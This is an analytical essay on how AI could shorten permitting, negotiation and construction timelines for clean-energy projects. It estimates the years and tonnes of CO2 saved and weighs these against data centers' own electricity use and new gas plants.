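In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change as more people or institutions have to agree, and as their aims grow further apart. The same reasoning applies to a power line. If it needs ten independent approvals and has a 90% chance of getting each one, its chance of getting all ten is about 35%. Raising each chance to 95% increases the overall chance to about 60%, and so does cutting the number of approvals from ten to five. In practice approvals aren't independent, because a bad project tends to fail everywhere, but a long list of approvals still makes a project more likely to fail.

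By Tsebelis's logic, many veto points should also make a country's climate laws hard to repeal, but they didn't protect the American tax credits. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, but budget bills need only a simple majority. Democrats used a budget bill to expand the credits in 2022, and Republicans used one to cut them in 2025, each time by 51 votes to 50. A stop-work order needs even less agreement. In the United States, therefore, many people can block a clean energy project at the start, and a few can reverse a favorable decision later.

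Opponents also learn how a law affects them after it passes. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), Leah Stokes, who led the study of wind opposition described earlier, examines clean energy laws in four states. She finds that some laws passed because nobody could tell how large their effects would be, an uncertainty she calls the "fog of enactment". Once utilities and fossil fuel companies saw what the laws cost them, they lobbied, went to court and supported friendly candidates to weaken the laws.

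The Ohio utility FirstEnergy secretly paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the state's House of Representatives. In 2019 the state passed a law that rescued two nuclear plants, subsidized two old coal plants and weakened its renewable energy target. The speaker was later sentenced to 20 years in prison.

Matto Mildenberger's *Carbon Captured* (2020) compares Norway, Australia and the United States and finds that polluting industries have allies on both the left and the right, because their owners influence conservative parties and their unions influence parties of the left. Whichever side governs, some of its allies therefore want climate policy weakened. BAAJA had the support of many of those unions and businesses, probably because it promises more construction of every kind and doesn't require any coal or gas plant to close.

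### AI as a legal drafter

BAAJA was 417 pages when the senators introduced it, according to News From The States' *Bipartisan permitting bill in Congress could speed energy projects* (2026). Lawyers spent the following weeks looking for loopholes, and Heatmap's *Why Project Certainty Is the Thorniest Part of the Permitting Bill* (2026) describes what they found. One passage would have exempted fully permitted projects from all future regulations, apparently by accident. Another might have let a company arrange a delay to its own permit and then win a large payment in court.

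AI could do much of this work in an afternoon. It could check how each clause interacts with older laws, and take the role of a lawyer for a mining company, a tribe or a hostile president to look for ways to abuse the text. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance about water meters without knowing that a councilman had written it with ChatGPT. Today's models are far better than the ones available then.

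But BAAJA was slow because of the negotiations, not the drafting. They took years, and the bill became law 64 days after the senators released it. Nat Keohane, who runs a climate policy group that supported the bill, told Heatmap that some of its odd passages were mistakes while others might be part of the deal. An AI system could flag the ambiguities, but only the negotiators know which ones they left in to get both sides to agree.

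Stokes's research suggests that uncertainty about a law's effects sometimes helps it pass. If so, software that shows every company exactly what it stands to lose could make climate laws harder to enact. The potential winners would get better forecasts too, but a coal company that expects to lose $500 million will act on its forecast, while ten million households that expect to save $50 each mostly won't.

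### Bargains and compensation

Better policy design could help because clean energy can produce more than enough gains to compensate those who lose from it. When Germany wanted coal plants to close early, it could have offered a fixed payment, but it didn't know how little each owner would accept, and the owners had no reason to reveal it. In 2020 it instead held auctions in which owners competed for closure payments. The first auction bought out 4.8 GW for €317 million, or about €66,000 per megawatt, when the maximum was €165,000. Paying the maximum for the same plants would have cost the government about €790 million.

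Some of those plants might have closed soon anyway, so the government may still have overpaid. But the auction shows how a good rule can reveal a price that outside analysts couldn't calculate. AI could design and test many such rules, for example by simulating how owners would try to cheat.

Compensation can change votes as well. Before Spain's government closed most of the country's coal mines, it agreed with unions and mining companies on a package worth about €250 million, including early retirement and retraining. Diane Bolet and colleagues compared coal towns with similar places and found that the governing party gained about two percentage points in the coal towns at the next election. However, the terms could be generous because those towns had only a few thousand miners left.

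When a government negotiates to close a single coal plant and is the only buyer, no competition reveals the lowest price the owner would accept. Suppose the owner would close the plant for $300 million and the closure is worth $500 million to the public. Both sides could gain from a deal, but the owner does better by claiming to need $450 million, and the government may walk away. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when both sides hide what a deal is worth to them, and neither knows whether a deal is possible, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens without outside money. AI could narrow the government's guess at the owner's lowest price by estimating the plant's profits from public data. The owner will still have information that the government's AI lacks, and can use AI to bluff.

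It is harder to get each side to trust the other's promises. A coal region that accepts retraining money today has to trust future governments to honor the deal. Democrats who voted for BAAJA took a similar risk, because its limits on lawsuits apply whoever is president, while its protection for wind farms depends partly on officials who have tried to stop wind farms. Courts, contracts and payments in advance make each side keep its word in a way that better estimates of their gains don't.

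### What better information has done for climate policy

Canada's carbon tax was a good test of whether voters will support a policy once they know it pays them. The government returned most of the money to households, and the typical household got back more than it paid directly in tax. A 2022 study by Mildenberger and colleagues found that many Canadians underestimated their rebate, but that telling them the correct amount did little to increase support for the tax. The government stopped charging consumers the tax in April 2025.

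AI can probably persuade better than the leaflets and information campaigns of the past. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that short conversations with AI systems changed people's political opinions, and that packing the conversations with facts worked best. The methods that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. However, the participants had agreed to take part, and no opposing chatbot tried to change their minds back afterwards. A climate campaign could face that opposition, because oil companies can buy the same technology.

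People who see climate politics as a struggle over power would add that a lack of information often isn't the obstacle. Most of the private investment that followed the 2022 tax credits went to districts with Republican representatives. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all of the credits. Most of those still in office voted to cut the credits the following July. They knew what their districts stood to lose but had other reasons to vote with their party.

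Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale explain in a 2021 article why bargaining fails with some opponents. A company that owns little besides oil fields or coal mines may not survive a serious climate policy, so it has reason to spend almost anything to stop one. A utility that owns coal plants can build wind farms and charge its customers for them. AI is likely to help most with companies like the utility, by finding terms that leave them better off. The coal company would need compensation worth as much as its business, which governments rarely offer. Supporters of climate policy then have to win the vote over its opposition, which gets easier as more people earn a living from solar, batteries and power lines.

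AI has also affected this balance through data centers' demand for electricity. Geman notes that BAAJA passed while lawmakers were under pressure over that demand and rising power prices. The demand gave gas companies, solar developers and construction unions a reason to want the same law. It also gave them a reason to build more gas plants, so it is far from clear that the climate will gain overall. Even with that support, the House almost didn't vote on the bill. At the start of the day, Republican leaders weren't sure they had enough members present to win the procedural vote that came first.

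## How many years could be saved in all?

If AI only did the thinking faster, a large American solar farm would open about a year sooner, a power line across several states a year and a half sooner, and a nuclear plant two years sooner. Better laws and contracts would raise those savings to about two, four and a half, and seven years. A whole country would finish decarbonizing at most about a year sooner with faster thinking alone, and perhaps six or seven years sooner with all these changes. Most of that larger gain would come from completing more projects each year. These numbers depend on several guesses, which are listed below.

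The tables cover the three ways to save time described earlier: a direct speed-up, working around slow steps, and changing the constraints. Each case includes the one before it.

### A solar farm with batteries

This estimate starts with the hypothetical 66-month solar farm from earlier. Batteries shouldn't delay it, assuming they arrive within a year and crews install them while mounting the panels.

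| Step (months) | Today | Direct speed-up | Working around | Changing constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Grid study | 36 | 24 | 18 | 9 |
| County permit | 18 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Transformer delivery | 30 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Construction | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Whole project | 66 | 53 | 46 | 40 |
| Critical step | Grid study | Transformer | Grid study | County permit |

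(The grid study, permit and transformer run side by side, so the columns don't add up to the totals.)

- With a direct speed-up, the grid study takes a year less. MISO's software saved perhaps a year and a half on its first phase, but restudies used up some of that.
- To work around slow steps, the developer picks a spot with spare grid capacity in a county with simple rules, and finds a transformer factory with a free slot.
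- To change the constraints, the grid operator charges a fixed connection fee, as SPP plans to, and buyers place firm orders for standard transformers.

If software saved two years on the grid study instead of one, the direct speed-up case would still take 53 months, because the developer would still be waiting for the transformer. If the software saved only six months, the project would take 58 months.

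### A line across several states

Large transmission projects often take 7 to 15 years from initial planning to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Barriers to Building*. The line in this table takes 11. Its planning time matches MISO's, its federal review time is the average for transmission lines in Bennon and Wilson's study, and its construction time matches SunZia's. The other two rows are guesses, chosen to put the total in the middle of the range. The table leaves out lawsuits.

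| Step (years) | Today | Direct speed-up | Working around | Changing constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Agreeing who pays | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| State approvals | 4 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| Federal review (at the same time) | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Construction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Whole project | 11 | 9.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Slower approval | States | States | States | Federal review |

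AI halves planning time but barely affects approvals. It then finds a route with less federal land and a design that gives each state a reason to agree. Finally, a standard formula determines who pays, and FERC can approve the line if a state refuses. BAAJA moves federal law in that direction, but FERC still has to write the rules.

The 6.5-year figure is optimistic. Texas took over eight years from passing the law to finishing the last line, even with one commission in charge and hardly any federal land to cross. But Texas was building a whole network rather than a single line.

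Doubling the time for state approvals to eight years makes legal change look much more valuable. The line then takes 15 years today and 13.5 with a direct speed-up. If FERC can still step in after a year and a half, changing the constraints keeps the total at 6.5 years, which saves 8.5 years. If the states needed only two years, the federal review would determine the schedule, and the line would open only about two months sooner than it does today.

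### A nuclear plant

The last schedule follows the first new reactor at Vogtle, starting when the company applies for a license. Its steps come one after another, so saving a year on any of them saves a year overall.

| Step (years) | Today | Direct speed-up | Working around | Changing constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Site preparation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Construction | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5.5 |
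| Whole project | 15 | 13 | 10 | 8 |

AI speeds up the work directly by drafting the application, checking drawings and catching missing inspection records. The company then works around slow steps by choosing a finished design and an existing nuclear site. If the constraints also change, the regulator meets its 18-month limit, and a firm order for a series of reactors keeps the same workers together. Construction then takes about as long as it did at Zhangzhou in China. The first reactors in the series would take longer, because the workers would still be learning.

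The least certain number is the two years that a finished design saves during construction. If it saves only one year, the "working around" total rises from 10 years to 11, and if it saves four, the total falls to 8. Licensing matters less, since even an instant license would save only another year and a half in the last column.

### Finishing more projects or finishing them sooner?

The estimates so far are based on every project succeeding, but fewer than 60 of every 100 American projects that sign a grid connection agreement reach operation. Suppose developers start 100 GW of solar projects a year and complete 60 GW. They could shorten every new project by 13 months, as in the direct speed-up case, or complete 80 GW of projects without shortening any of them.

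Shortening projects brings forward 13 months' worth of new capacity, or 65 GW, and the country then stays 65 GW ahead of where it would have been. Completing more projects adds nothing for five and a half years, then 20 GW every year. After nearly nine years it has added more capacity than shortening projects has, and after twelve or thirteen it has led to more electricity generated in total.

So saving time helps more with a 2035 target, and raising the completion rate helps more with a 2050 target. The size of the improvement matters too. If developers completed 65 GW instead of 80, installed capacity wouldn't catch up for more than 18 years.

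Faster licensing saves time on a reactor only if the reactor is finished. The United States began building two pairs of AP1000 reactors and finished only the pair at Vogtle. The owners of the other pair, in South Carolina, abandoned construction in 2017 after spending billions of dollars.

AI could raise the completion rate by warning developers about bad sites before they spend much money. But unless developers have better sites to move to, they just cancel earlier, which saves money without adding any clean power.

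### Why full factories limit the gain

Faster approvals bring forward only one batch of projects. At the American pace of 49 GW a year, that batch would be about 53 GW if every project took 13 months less. If factories and crews could handle only 10% more work than usual, they would need almost 11 years to build it.

Easier permits would also speed up gas plants, which compete with clean projects. Gas plants take a median of 41 months from applying for a grid connection to operating, compared with 48 to 54 for solar and wind, according to Berkeley Lab figures cited in *Glass Half Full* (Bermel 2026), a research commentary from MIT. Bermel expects permitting reform to favor clean energy, because clean projects need more land and new power lines, and make up about 95% of the queue for grid connections. That share is probably falling, since the gas capacity in the queues rose by 86% in 2025.

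Suppose a country needs 30 more years of construction at today's pace. For simplicity, we can assume all its projects are like the solar farm.

| Case | Time per project | Share completed | Yearly output | Years to finish | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 66 months | 60% | 100% | 30 | – |
| Direct speed-up | 53 months | 60% | 100%, after a surge | 28.9 | 1.1 |
| Working around | 46 months | 66% | 110% | 27.6 | 2.4 |
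| Changing constraints | 40 months | 80% | 133% | 23.3 | 6.7 |

The completion rates are guesses. The direct speed-up case also needs factories and crews to work at double their usual rate for 13 months. If they're already at full capacity, the country saves no time. In the other two cases, factories and crews grow just enough to handle the higher yearly output, starting when the first faster projects are ready.

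Halving the time saved per project in the last case, from 26 months to 13, cuts the total saving only from 6.7 years to 6.4. Halving the growth in output cuts the total to 3.8 years. Doubling the growth raises the total to 10.7 years, but developers would then have to complete every project they start, or start more projects.

The answer could be worse than the table suggests, because a solar farm is the quickest of the three projects. If the country runs out of room on its power lines, progress will depend on how fast it can build new ones. The answer could also be better, since the table assumes that factories wouldn't otherwise expand over 30 years, and solar factories have been growing very quickly.

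### From years to tonnes

If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, a graph of them is a triangle. Its height is today's annual emissions, E, and its base is the number of years until zero. Finishing N years sooner shortens the base, so the saving is:

`Saving = E × N / 2`

With E at about 38 billion tonnes, each year saved avoids 19 billion tonnes, so saving five years avoids 95 billion. If the whole world made the gains in the table, it would avoid about 21 billion tonnes with a direct speed-up, 46 billion by also working around steps and 127 billion by also changing constraints.

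The world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of CO2 and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. For 2°C, the figure is 1,035 billion tonnes. The extra half degree therefore corresponds to 885 billion tonnes, so cutting emissions by 95 billion tonnes would avoid about a twentieth of a degree of warming.

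The timing matters as much as the number of years saved. Suppose emissions would otherwise reach zero in 2050. If the world could jump five years ahead on that path today, it would avoid about 170 billion tonnes of emissions. If it followed the old path until 2045 and then suddenly stopped emitting, it would also reach zero five years early, but it would avoid only 20 billion tonnes because emissions would already be low. A quick reform of an ordinary permit could therefore do more for the climate than a reactor program that saves many more years but starts in the late 2030s.

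### What models say about slow building

Princeton University's REPEAT Project models how US policy affects emissions. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included large tax credits for clean energy. Soon afterwards, Jenkins, Farbes and colleagues (2022) asked in *Electricity Transmission is Key to Unlock the Full Potential* what would happen if the country couldn't build power lines fast enough to use those credits.

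| Yearly growth of the high-voltage grid | Extra US emissions in 2030 | Share of the law's cuts lost |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.3% (no limit) | – | – |
| 1.5% | 200 million tonnes | About 25% |
| 1% (the recent pace) | 800 million tonnes | Over 80% |

The first half percentage point of added growth matters far more than the rest. At 1% growth, the law would even have increased coal use, because electric cars and heat pumps would need power that wind and solar farms couldn't deliver.

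The team's next report lowered the estimated loss from 80% to about 50% and projected a slower start for clean energy, Utility Dive reported. Congress has since removed much of the law, so neither figure is still a forecast. The model also sets a limit on grid growth without representing what causes it, so it can't show how much of the loss better planning would prevent.

The schedule for the multi-state line allows a rough estimate. Suppose the same teams start a new line whenever they finish one, so the number of lines they build rises in proportion as projects get shorter. A direct speed-up would then raise grid growth from 1% a year to about 1.2%. Changing the constraints would raise it to about 1.7%, which is above the rate at which Jenkins and colleagues found most of the benefit.

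Bermel uses another model to measure how many years the 2025 changes in US policy delay clean power, comparing the old tax credits and power plant rules with what remains of them. Between 2025 and 2035, clean capacity reaches a given level an average of four years later than it would have under the old policies. The lag is about 2.5 years for solar and batteries and 11.5 years for onshore wind. The 13 months that a direct speed-up saves on a solar farm would offset less than half of the solar lag.

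Her model has the same limit on yearly construction with or without the credits. She concludes that restoring the credits would only move the country towards that limit, while permitting reform would raise the limit. This is plausible but untested, because she didn't model a permitting reform.

With the power plant rules gone, coal plants close more slowly and generate 91% more electricity on average over the decade. Building clean power sooner cuts emissions only if something else burns less fuel as a result, which may not happen when a new solar farm supplies a new data center.

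Another estimate of the extra emissions from delay is much lower. *Scaling Energy Infrastructure* (2025), from the renewable energy trade group ACORE, cites 80 to 120 million tonnes of extra CO2 from slow permits for electricity projects, about what the world emits in a day.

### Published estimates of AI's savings

Most published estimates of how AI could cut emissions count savings from running things more efficiently, not from building them sooner. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut CO2 emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. Examples include better control of heating and cooling, which saves around 10% of a building's energy, and better driving and route choice, which saves 5–10% in transport. An article by IEA analysts in RiEnergia puts the total at around 5% of emissions, far less than climate goals require.

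The IEA estimate excludes any breakthroughs that AI might make, so it could be too low. But it also assumes that companies and households adopt these tools widely, and the IEA sees "no momentum" that would ensure this. The effect could be marginal, or people could cancel it out by switching from trains to self-driving cars.

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher estimate of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. It rates how affordable, attractive and accessible each clean technology would be with and without AI, then uses adoption curves from similar technologies to estimate how quickly people would switch.

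| Sector | Main effect of AI | Yearly saving by 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | More electricity from the same wind and solar farms | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Better and cheaper alternative proteins | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars | More sharing, cheaper electric cars | 0.5–0.6 |

Without food, which isn't an energy source in the usual sense, the saving is about 2.3 billion tonnes. Most of that comes from assuming that AI can raise the output of wind and solar farms by up to 20%. That percentage looks too high to me as a worldwide figure, because software can't increase the amount of wind a site gets.

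A 20% gain would have to come mostly from power that grids now waste, so they would have to be wasting about a sixth of potential output today. China wasted about that share of its potential wind power in 2016, but few places waste that much now.

Stern and colleagues also leave out rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper, and their data aren't public. But they leave out any help AI gives with investment and policy, which is most of what the three schedules cover, so the two kinds of saving can largely be added together.

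The two estimates are easier to compare in months. If the IEA's saving grew steadily from nothing in 2026 to 1.4 billion tonnes a year in 2035, it would total about 6 billion tonnes by then, as much as finishing decarbonization four months sooner would save. The energy part of the higher estimate would equal six or seven months.

Critics doubt that the savings will arrive on time. illuminem, a sustainability website, compares them to carbon offsets, which often use promised future cuts to justify emissions today. RMI's *The Diffusion Problem*, by a former member of Microsoft's AI for Earth program, argues that good tools already exist but institutions are slow to use them. Utilities can buy better demand forecasts, for example, but the team that runs them doesn't decide what to build, and purchasing takes five to seven years. If that's right, a tool ready in 2027 may not affect a utility's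 decisions until after 2032.

### AI's own electricity

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, around 3% of the world's total, and projects that their emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035. Twenty years at that level would add 7 billion tonnes, the same as finishing decarbonization four or five months later.

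AI could add more emissions indirectly. The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. If emissions rose by the same percentage from today's level, that would add 0.4 to 1.5 billion tonnes a year, which could exceed the savings in the IEA's widespread adoption case. Much of the growth would be in rich countries with cleaner energy, so the lower half of that range is more likely.

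The gas plants are harder to predict. US gas capacity in development rose 50% to 378 GW, and the part tied to data centers nearly doubled in six months (Martos, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*). A handful of the Texas projects would emit over 100 million tons of greenhouse gases a year (Baddour, 2026, *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*).

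Developers will probably never build most of this. BloombergNEF, a research firm, tracks 165 GW of American gas projects proposed alongside data centers but doesn't treat them as a forecast, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers*. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Gas turbines are also sold out for years, although developers are switching to engines that arrive sooner and pollute more, according to *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled* (Chacko, 2026).

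Even so, construction of data centers' own power plants is speeding up. Thomas (2026), whose company sells data on these plants, reports in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that running capacity nearly doubled between the summer and October, from about 2 GW, and that capacity under construction roughly quadrupled. Developers build the plants to avoid waiting for the grid, and Bermel cites industry estimates that one can be ready in about 18 months. This is a very effective way to avoid the wait, but it adds emissions.

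If developers built all 165 GW, ran the plants 60% of the time and emitted 0.45 tonnes per megawatt-hour, they would emit about 390 million tonnes a year, more than the IEA projects for all the world's data centers in 2035. Over 30 years that would be nearly 12 billion tonnes, equivalent to a delay of about seven months. If they built 27 GW, the delay would be about five weeks.

AI companies are also paying for clean power. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have signed deals supporting more than 20 GW of nuclear capacity, Bermel notes, though most of it won't come online until the 2030s. If those orders lead to the long series of identical reactors in the nuclear schedule, they could save other buyers years, but the gas plants will be running well before the reactors are.
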